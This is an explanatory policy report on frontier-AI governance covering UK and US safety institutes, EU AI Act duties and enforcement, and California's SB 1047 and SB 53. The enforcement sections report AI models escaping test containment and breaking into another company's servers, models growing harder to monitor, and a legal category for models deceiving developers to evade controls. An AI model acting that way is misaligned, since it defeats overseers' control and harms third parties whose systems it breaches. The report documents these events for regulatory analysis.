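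Ministers still say they are willing to legislate. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in October 2026, without saying what would make it necessary. The month before, a parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill. Burnham replied that agreement on international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported.

The government has a practical reason to wait. Most frontier developers are American, and a company that disliked a British law could release its models late in the UK or not at all. But a short, narrow bill could give AISI a right to test the most capable models sold in Britain and a duty to publish its main findings. That would put into law roughly what the companies accepted at Bletchley. If the government waits for the G20, even this modest step will depend on governments that have just agreed to be cautious about new AI regulators.

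### Narrower work or a safer label?

Critics saw both name changes as signs that governments were abandoning part of the institutes' job. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute saw the UK pivoting from safety towards national security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objected to AISI's work with the defence laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* argued that frontier models carry security risks of their own when armed forces use them. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described the American change as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

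Others thought the new names had protected the institutes' work. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the American institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. The institute's survival had been in doubt, since Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office. His officials could more easily keep an office with "standards" and "innovation" in its title than one with "safety".

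The evidence for a narrower remit is strongest on bias, which AISI dropped, and on CAISI's priorities in early 2026. On the most severe risks, the British record supports the view that the new name protected the institute's work. AISI kept loss of control in its remit, received more money, and published a detailed study of a model that misbehaved without being instructed to. The evidence on CAISI is mixed. Its new name probably helped it survive 2025, and it later signed agreements with more developers than its predecessor had. But the centre depended on the administration's goodwill, so the White House could still remove its director and, according to the Journal, halt its reports.

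## What does the EU AI Act demand of frontier developers, and what was delayed?

The British and US governments still rely on frontier developers to cooperate voluntarily, but the EU made some of that cooperation compulsory in August 2025. Its AI Act puts legal duties on any company that offers a frontier model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties with fines. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, but not the duties on frontier models.

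### From regulating uses to regulating models

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI by its intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, set strict requirements for high-risk ones and left most of the rest alone. EU product law often works this way, with a manufacturer stating what a machine is for and then showing that it is safe for that purpose.

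A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because its developer can't list the uses in advance. If a small firm built a hiring tool on another company's model, the 2021 draft would have put most of the duties on the small firm, though only the model's developer knew how the model was trained. The member states' governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, started working on the problem in late 2021. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, they agreed on a position that would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, with the details to follow.

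The European Parliament went further in the version it adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. This version gave developers of "foundation models" their own duties, including assessing and reducing risks before release and publishing a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The Parliament and the Council then had to agree on one text, and by October the negotiators were discussing a two-tier system with heavier duties for the most powerful models.

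France, Germany and Italy nearly kept rules for AI models out of the Act in November 2023, within weeks of signing the Bletchley Declaration. In a joint paper, they argued that the risks came from applications of AI and not from the underlying technology, so the Act should regulate only applications. For models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. Developers would have published model cards, short descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails.

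The three governments had domestic companies to protect. France had Mistral AI, whose advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both firms were trying to catch up with much richer American rivals and feared that compliance would cost them proportionally more. The two-tier system was a fairly good answer to this worry, because a rule that applied only to the largest models would have spared a small developer until it caught up. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent alternative.

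The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. It included the binding duties for general-purpose models that the Parliament wanted, with stricter duties for the most capable, as well as the lighter treatment of open-source models and large role for codes of practice that the three governments wanted. President Macron complained within days that Europe was regulating things it would no longer invent, but all the member states, including France, endorsed the deal on 2 February 2024. The Parliament approved the final text on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with different parts taking effect over the following three years.

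### What every general-purpose developer must do

The duties on models took effect on 2 August 2025. In guidelines from the month before, the Commission treated a model as general-purpose if its developer had used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it could generate text, speech, images or video. A developer of such a model has to:

- keep technical documentation on how it built and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
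- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and to meet their own duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Open-source developers are exempt from this requirement and from the first two duties, unless their model falls into the heavier tier.

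These rules are mostly about disclosure and would not require a developer to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The later deadline matters little for frontier policy because few of those models will still be near the frontier by then.

### The extra duties above 10^25 FLOP

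The heavier tier covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's term for frontier models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. When negotiators chose that figure, GPT-4 was probably above it and few other models were. By May 2026, about eighteen models were above it, according to estimates that CSIS cites.

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the compute, but the Commission decides. The Act then adds four duties:

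1. Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
4. Protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

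The Act doesn't require a licence, so a developer can release a model without prior approval. The Commission can act after release, and its strongest powers include making a company withdraw a model from the EU market.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its size, training data, test scores and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach.

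DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, shows why this power is useful. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active parameter for each piece of text processed. V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pieces of text, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek built on V3 to make R1, which the California report listed among its frontier models.

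A threshold combined with a power to designate models can therefore handle efficient training better than a threshold alone, provided that officials notice which models to designate. The Act assigns a scientific panel of independent experts to alert them. The Commission appointed the panel's members only in June 2026, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That was almost two years after the Act entered into force.

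### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't define an "adequate" level of cybersecurity or set a deadline for reporting an incident. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of this detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than a thousand participants commented. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties took effect.

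The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for all general-purpose developers, while the third is for developers of frontier models. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. It writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office.
2. For each new model, it considers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for others.
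3. It tests the model and estimates each risk. Independent outside evaluators have to take part, unless the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.
4. It compares the results with risk levels that it set beforehand, leaving a margin for error. It goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable.
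5. It puts safeguards on the model and protects its weights against thieves, including insiders.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.
7. It reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines. An initial report is due within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

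Much of this resembles the promises companies made in Seoul, and each company still sets its own risk levels. But the AI Office now receives the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. A company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and one that doesn't sign has to show this in some other way.

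### Who signed

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Cohere. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies at the centre of the 2023 dispute, also signed. Google said it still worried that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the Act required. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

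xAI's choice is interesting because the safety chapter is by far the most demanding of the three, yet it was the only one xAI would accept. The safety procedures were close to what the company had already promised in Seoul. The copyright chapter touched on the data it trained on, and so on lawsuits and licensing costs. Meta's argument about scope has some basis, since the Code is far more specific than the Act. The Act left the details to a code on purpose, though, and a developer that finds the Code too detailed is free to propose its own way of meeting the same duties.

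### Why the EU reopened the Act

The high-risk rules were due to apply to most listed uses from 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to be able to comply by following technical standards, which turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into things an engineer can measure. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline by a long way. National governments were late as well. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), citing a briefing by the Parliament's researchers, reports that only eight member states had told the Commission of their single contact points for supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

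On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI (an "omnibus" is an EU law that amends several others at once). Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have applied only once standards and similar guidance were ready, or by 2 December 2027 at the latest for most uses, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Companies would not have known their deadline until the Commission announced that the standards were available. The final law sets fixed dates instead.

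The Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed over AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They settled on 7 May, according to *EU AI Omnibus*, a briefing for companies' IT teams. That left less than three months to finish the law before the high-risk rules were due to start. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The EU published it on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it took effect three days later, six days before the deadline.

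### What moved and what stayed

The dates below come from the law firm Cooley.

| Rule | Date under the 2024 Act | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
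| At least one national "sandbox", where firms can try out AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including frontier models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including by fines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The original 2024 Act set the one-year gap between the last two rows. It scheduled the model duties with an early group of rules and the article on fines for the general starting date a year later. The Omnibus changed neither date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the amendments don't specifically address kept their old dates.

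The law did more than postpone things. The main additions and changes are:

- The EU banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. It came from the Parliament and was not in the Commission's proposal, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).
- The AI Office became the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the law clarifies the office's powers to inspect companies remotely and on site.
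- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI to a sufficient level. They have to take measures to support it.
- Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission is to write requirements for it under the EU's machinery law instead.
- Firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets now get some of the relief that the Act gave to smaller ones, such as simpler paperwork.
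- More companies may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary.

The second item matters most to frontier developers because the same company usually makes both a chatbot and its underlying model. Without the change, authorities in 27 countries could have supervised the chatbot while the AI Office supervised the model. National authorities keep the lead in some areas, such as policing and finance.

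### Was the delay a repair or a retreat?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay in its opening recitals, which state that late standards and late national authorities had made compliance "heavier than expected" and that the amendments were meant to fix this without lowering the level of protection. A company trying to obey the high-risk rules in August 2026 would have had to guess what regulators would accept. Large firms can pay lawyers to make that guess, but small ones often can't, so enforcing the old date might have favoured the large companies that critics of the delay most distrust.

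The way the Parliament and the Council amended the Commission's proposal also suggests that they did not intend to abandon the rules. They rejected some of the proposed cuts. They kept the duty to register a system in a public database when its maker decides that it falls outside the high-risk category, though with less paperwork, and they restored the "strictly necessary" test for sensitive data. They also replaced a movable start date with fixed ones.

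The case that the EU retreated rests partly on the pressure it faced in the months before the proposal. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that there would be no pause or grace period. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American firms. In September Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. By November the Commission was proposing one, and more than a hundred civil society groups were accusing it of dismantling digital rights.

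The law also softened the duty on staff training and took machinery out of most of the high-risk rules, and late standards gave no obvious reason for either change. The delay will have lasting effects because the Act generally doesn't apply the high-risk requirements to a system already on the market when the requirements start, unless someone substantially changes the system. Under this rule, many hiring tools sold between August 2026 and December 2027 will be exempt. Some governments were late in naming their own authorities, which helped to justify the delay, and they benefited from it too.

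Pressure and practical need both contributed to the delay, but the effective pressure seems to have come mainly from Europe. The July 2025 letter asked for a pause in both the general-purpose model rules and the high-risk rules, and its signatories got only the high-risk pause. If American pressure had decided the outcome, frontier developers would probably have got relief first, since most of them are American. Instead, the dates for their duties did not change, and the AI Office gained powers over their products. Washington could still influence how hard the Commission uses those powers.

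For high-risk systems, then, the delay was a partial retreat with a good technical excuse. For frontier models there was no delay.

### What the AI Office can do

Between August 2025 and August 2026 the duties on frontier developers were binding, but the Commission could not investigate a company, order it to change anything or fine it, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains. The AI Office spent the year in what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials discussed with developers how they assessed and reduced risks. It still treats these as its first tool. If they are not enough, it can now:

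1. demand documents and information;
2. demand access to a model so that it, or experts it appoints, can evaluate it;
3. require a company to reduce a risk;
4. restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the company withdraw or recall it;
5. impose a fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with sales of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. A separate regulation on procedure entered into force on 10 August. Among other things, it covers how developers must give access to a model and a company's right to see the file and answer preliminary findings before a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

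AISI and CAISI lack the second power. Before August 2026 the EU also had to rely on developers' goodwill. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, the EU's cybersecurity agency could see the model only because the company offered access. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, as saying that such access would become mandatory "where necessary".

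But a right to examine a model is of little use without people who know how to do it. Pisonero Hernández reports that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. AISI, by comparison, has more than a hundred technical experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

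### The first four months of enforcement

The powers arrived around the time that OpenAI disclosed, in July 2026, that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a corporate blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the breach under the Act, so his complaint may have been that the notice came after the post.

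The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that frontier developers received extra questions about their additional duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv, without naming companies, that the recipients included some developers of the most advanced models. Officials asked how the companies prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many had published little or nothing about their training data, a year after the Act began to require it.

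On 11 September Regnier, the spokesman who had ruled out a pause a year earlier, told reporters it was "high time" for the developers to get their models under control. He said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over particular incidents.

In October the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). It asked for every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The scientific panel, which had held a special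 meeting on the incidents on 9 October, contributed questions. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had questioned both companies but had not fined them or ordered them to change anything. That is not especially slow for a regulator that may have to defend its case in court, but developers can release several new models during an investigation.

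Some groups want the Commission to move faster and to check more for itself. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others, joined by two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use their full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked that regulators be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Otherwise, a company could avoid the heavier tier by understating its training compute.

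### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

The Commission may also face a legal obstacle. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the summer's break-ins happened during tests. Constantin and Stanciuc both report that lawyers have questioned whether the AI Office can act on the break-ins. The exclusion was meant to let researchers experiment freely, and it made sense when people assumed that an unreleased model could do little harm outside the laboratory.

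The Commission has some possible answers. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The duty to reduce systemic risks expressly covers risks from a model's development, which would mean little if development were always exempt. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that reaches another company's servers is operating in the real world, but the Act uses the phrase for planned trials and nobody planned these incidents, which weakens the argument. The Commission would have a simpler case if any of the models involved was already on sale in the EU, because its developer would then have all four duties for that model.

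OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, agreeing to continue developing a model only while its risks were acceptable. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act's legal reach. If a court accepted the lawyers' reading, the Commission would have to wait until a developer put a model on the market before asking how the model had behaved in testing. The Commission could keep a dangerous model from European customers, but the Act would give it little power to prevent another escape from a laboratory.

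## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed, and what did SB 53 keep?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that the European Commission is questioning, are both based in San Francisco. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have put duties on such companies before they started training a model, so the EU's doubt about models still in testing would hardly have arisen under it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

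### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) counted a newly trained model as a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. The bill also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year. The dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

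SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, as well as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that ordinary people could find elsewhere.

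A developer would have had to:

1. protect the model against theft and misuse, and build the ability to shut it down completely, before training began;
2. write a safety protocol, also before training, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it;
3. take reasonable care that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
4. assess the model before releasing it, or before using it for anything other than training and testing, and hold it back if an unreasonable risk remained;
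5. hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, give the auditor unredacted documents, and publish a redacted version of the findings;
6. report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The fourth duty would also have covered internal use, so a developer could not have used a dangerous model for its own research even if it kept the model from customers.

SB 1047 would also have applied to companies that rent out large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to check who the customer was, how they paid and whether they meant to train such a model. The company would also have needed a way to cut the customer off.

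Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued over any violation and asked a court to order the company to stop. If a violation harmed people or property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's regulations.

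### The fight over the bill

The bill had supporters and opponents both inside and outside the AI industry. Elon Musk, who runs a frontier developer, supported it, while Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic congresswoman from San Francisco, thought it could damage innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also supported it. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, names OpenAI among the opponents, and Meta and Google also objected. Anthropic became more supportive after amendments but still found parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous to us", as quoted in West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

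Much of the argument was about open-weight models. A developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers, and critics thought it unfair to hold the developer responsible for what those people did with them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that the bill would discourage programmers from building on open models. The final text addressed the shutdown problem by limiting the duty to models and copies that the developer still controlled.

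SB 1047 only partly addressed the concern about open models. A developer's duty of care extended to copies that other people had modified, including by removing the safeguards, unless someone had spent enough on fine-tuning to become the responsible developer. Before publishing a model's weights, a company would therefore have had to consider what the model could do without safeguards. That is reasonable for a model that might help somebody make a weapon, but it could have stopped companies from releasing some open models.

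Critics also worried that the bill would hurt small developers. Wiener replied that its duties applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, which left out most startups. This addressed direct costs well, but it did less to address the risk to the many startups that build products on other companies' open models and would lose out if those companies published fewer of them.

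Another question was whether anyone knew how to test for these dangers. Dario Amodei said Anthropic had thought the bill's core idea was good but feared that "all these precise tests" would be too rigid and soon out of date, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The final text, however, did not prescribe particular tests. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's protocol with those of other companies with similarly powerful models. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, describes most of the required safeguards as having a policy, publishing it and following it.

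This flexibility also left developers uncertain about what the bill prohibited. It banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk, but a developer could not know in advance how much risk a court would consider unreasonable. The science was so unsettled that two competent experts could have disagreed about the same model.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom did not dispute the danger. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and rejected the view that California had no business with risks to national security. He gave three main reasons for the veto:

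- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.
- It took no account of where people used a system, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.
- It did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. The US AI Safety Institute was already developing guidance on national security risks from evidence.

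The third reason has held up least well, because President Trump soon revoked the executive order behind much of the institute's work. The second was weak from the start, because most of the bill's duties concerned how a company built and released a model, regardless of how people later used it.

Wiener said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the campaign groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had backed the bill, called the decision a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

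### Was size a poor guide to danger?

Events since the veto have largely supported Newsom on this point. Three months after it, DeepSeek released V3, the base for its frontier model R1. Training V3 took about a thirtieth of SB 1047's compute threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were also below the threshold.

Wiener's bill had a partial remedy, since the state agency could have lowered the compute threshold every year. But the legislature would have had to amend the law to change the $100 million minimum training cost. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, so the bill would not have covered that model at any compute threshold.

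Still, a threshold that misses some dangerous models is better fixed by adding another way to cover them, as the EU did, than by leaving the largest models uncovered too. Newsom probably objected more to what SB 1047 required than to which models it covered. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and gives no agency the power to change it, but drops the earlier bill's duty to prevent harm.

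### The California Report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading experts would help the state develop rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released the final report on 17 June.

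The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, by Bommasani and colleagues, did not endorse any bill. It mainly argued that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and that governments need this knowledge to make good rules. It cited the history of tobacco and oil companies, which hid what they knew about cancer and climate change from the public while lawmakers were deciding what to do. The report did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but it cited an index on which major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society.

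They called their approach "trust but verify", and it had several parts:

- Developers should publish more about their safety practices, security and tests. Much of this information already exists inside the companies, so publishing it should be fairly cheap.
- Outsiders should be able to check the claims. Many developers' terms of service discourage this, so independent researchers need legal protection against bans and lawsuits.
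- Employees who report dangers need protection, perhaps even when the company has broken only its own policy and no law.
- Developers should have to report incidents, as airlines and others already do, while users may report them voluntarily. The definition of an incident should start narrow, so that important reports do not get lost among trivial ones.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy addressed Newsom's main objection by recommending against thresholds based on training compute alone. It also recommended a way to update both the thresholds and the metrics they use. It advised against general thresholds for company size, since a small firm such as DeepSeek can build an influential model.

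The California Report on Frontier AI Policy found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and several developers had reported that their models were close to helping novices make biological weapons. Newsom had asked for better evidence before accepting strict rules. Although the new evidence gave more cause for concern, SB 53 demanded much less than SB 1047.

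### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 started as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, three weeks after the report, Wiener expanded it to cover transparency. His office presented it as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. The Assembly passed the final version by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September.

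The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, gives no general start date. California laws without one normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the start date.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

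SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that its models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework covers ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

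The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. For example, a developer must describe how it approaches outside assessment, but could state that it rarely uses any. It may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside involvement. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details but generally have to explain why.

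**Incident reports.** A frontier developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
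3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This list is narrow enough to miss serious warnings. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under the first item until somebody got hurt. If a model broke into another company's servers during a test, as several did in the summer of 2026, the incident would probably fall outside all four items unless somebody was injured. Under SB 1047, a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls could have counted as a reportable incident even if nobody was injured, provided it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

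Under SB 53, a developer may not punish or silence employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in charge at the company. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Other employees are protected only by the state's general whistleblower law.

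Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and not following the company's own framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones must publish short reports and report incidents but face no civil penalty under that clause if they don't.

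### How the audit clause disappeared

For about seven weeks in 2025, SB 53 would have required annual audits by a third party to check whether a developer was following its own safety protocol. The audit amendments appear in the July edition of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

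On 5 September Wiener's bill lost the clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it in a second analysis among changes made to answer opponents, who included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry bodies. The same analysis records several other cuts since the July version:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
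- The revenue line for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Assessments of internal use became confidential.
- The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer.

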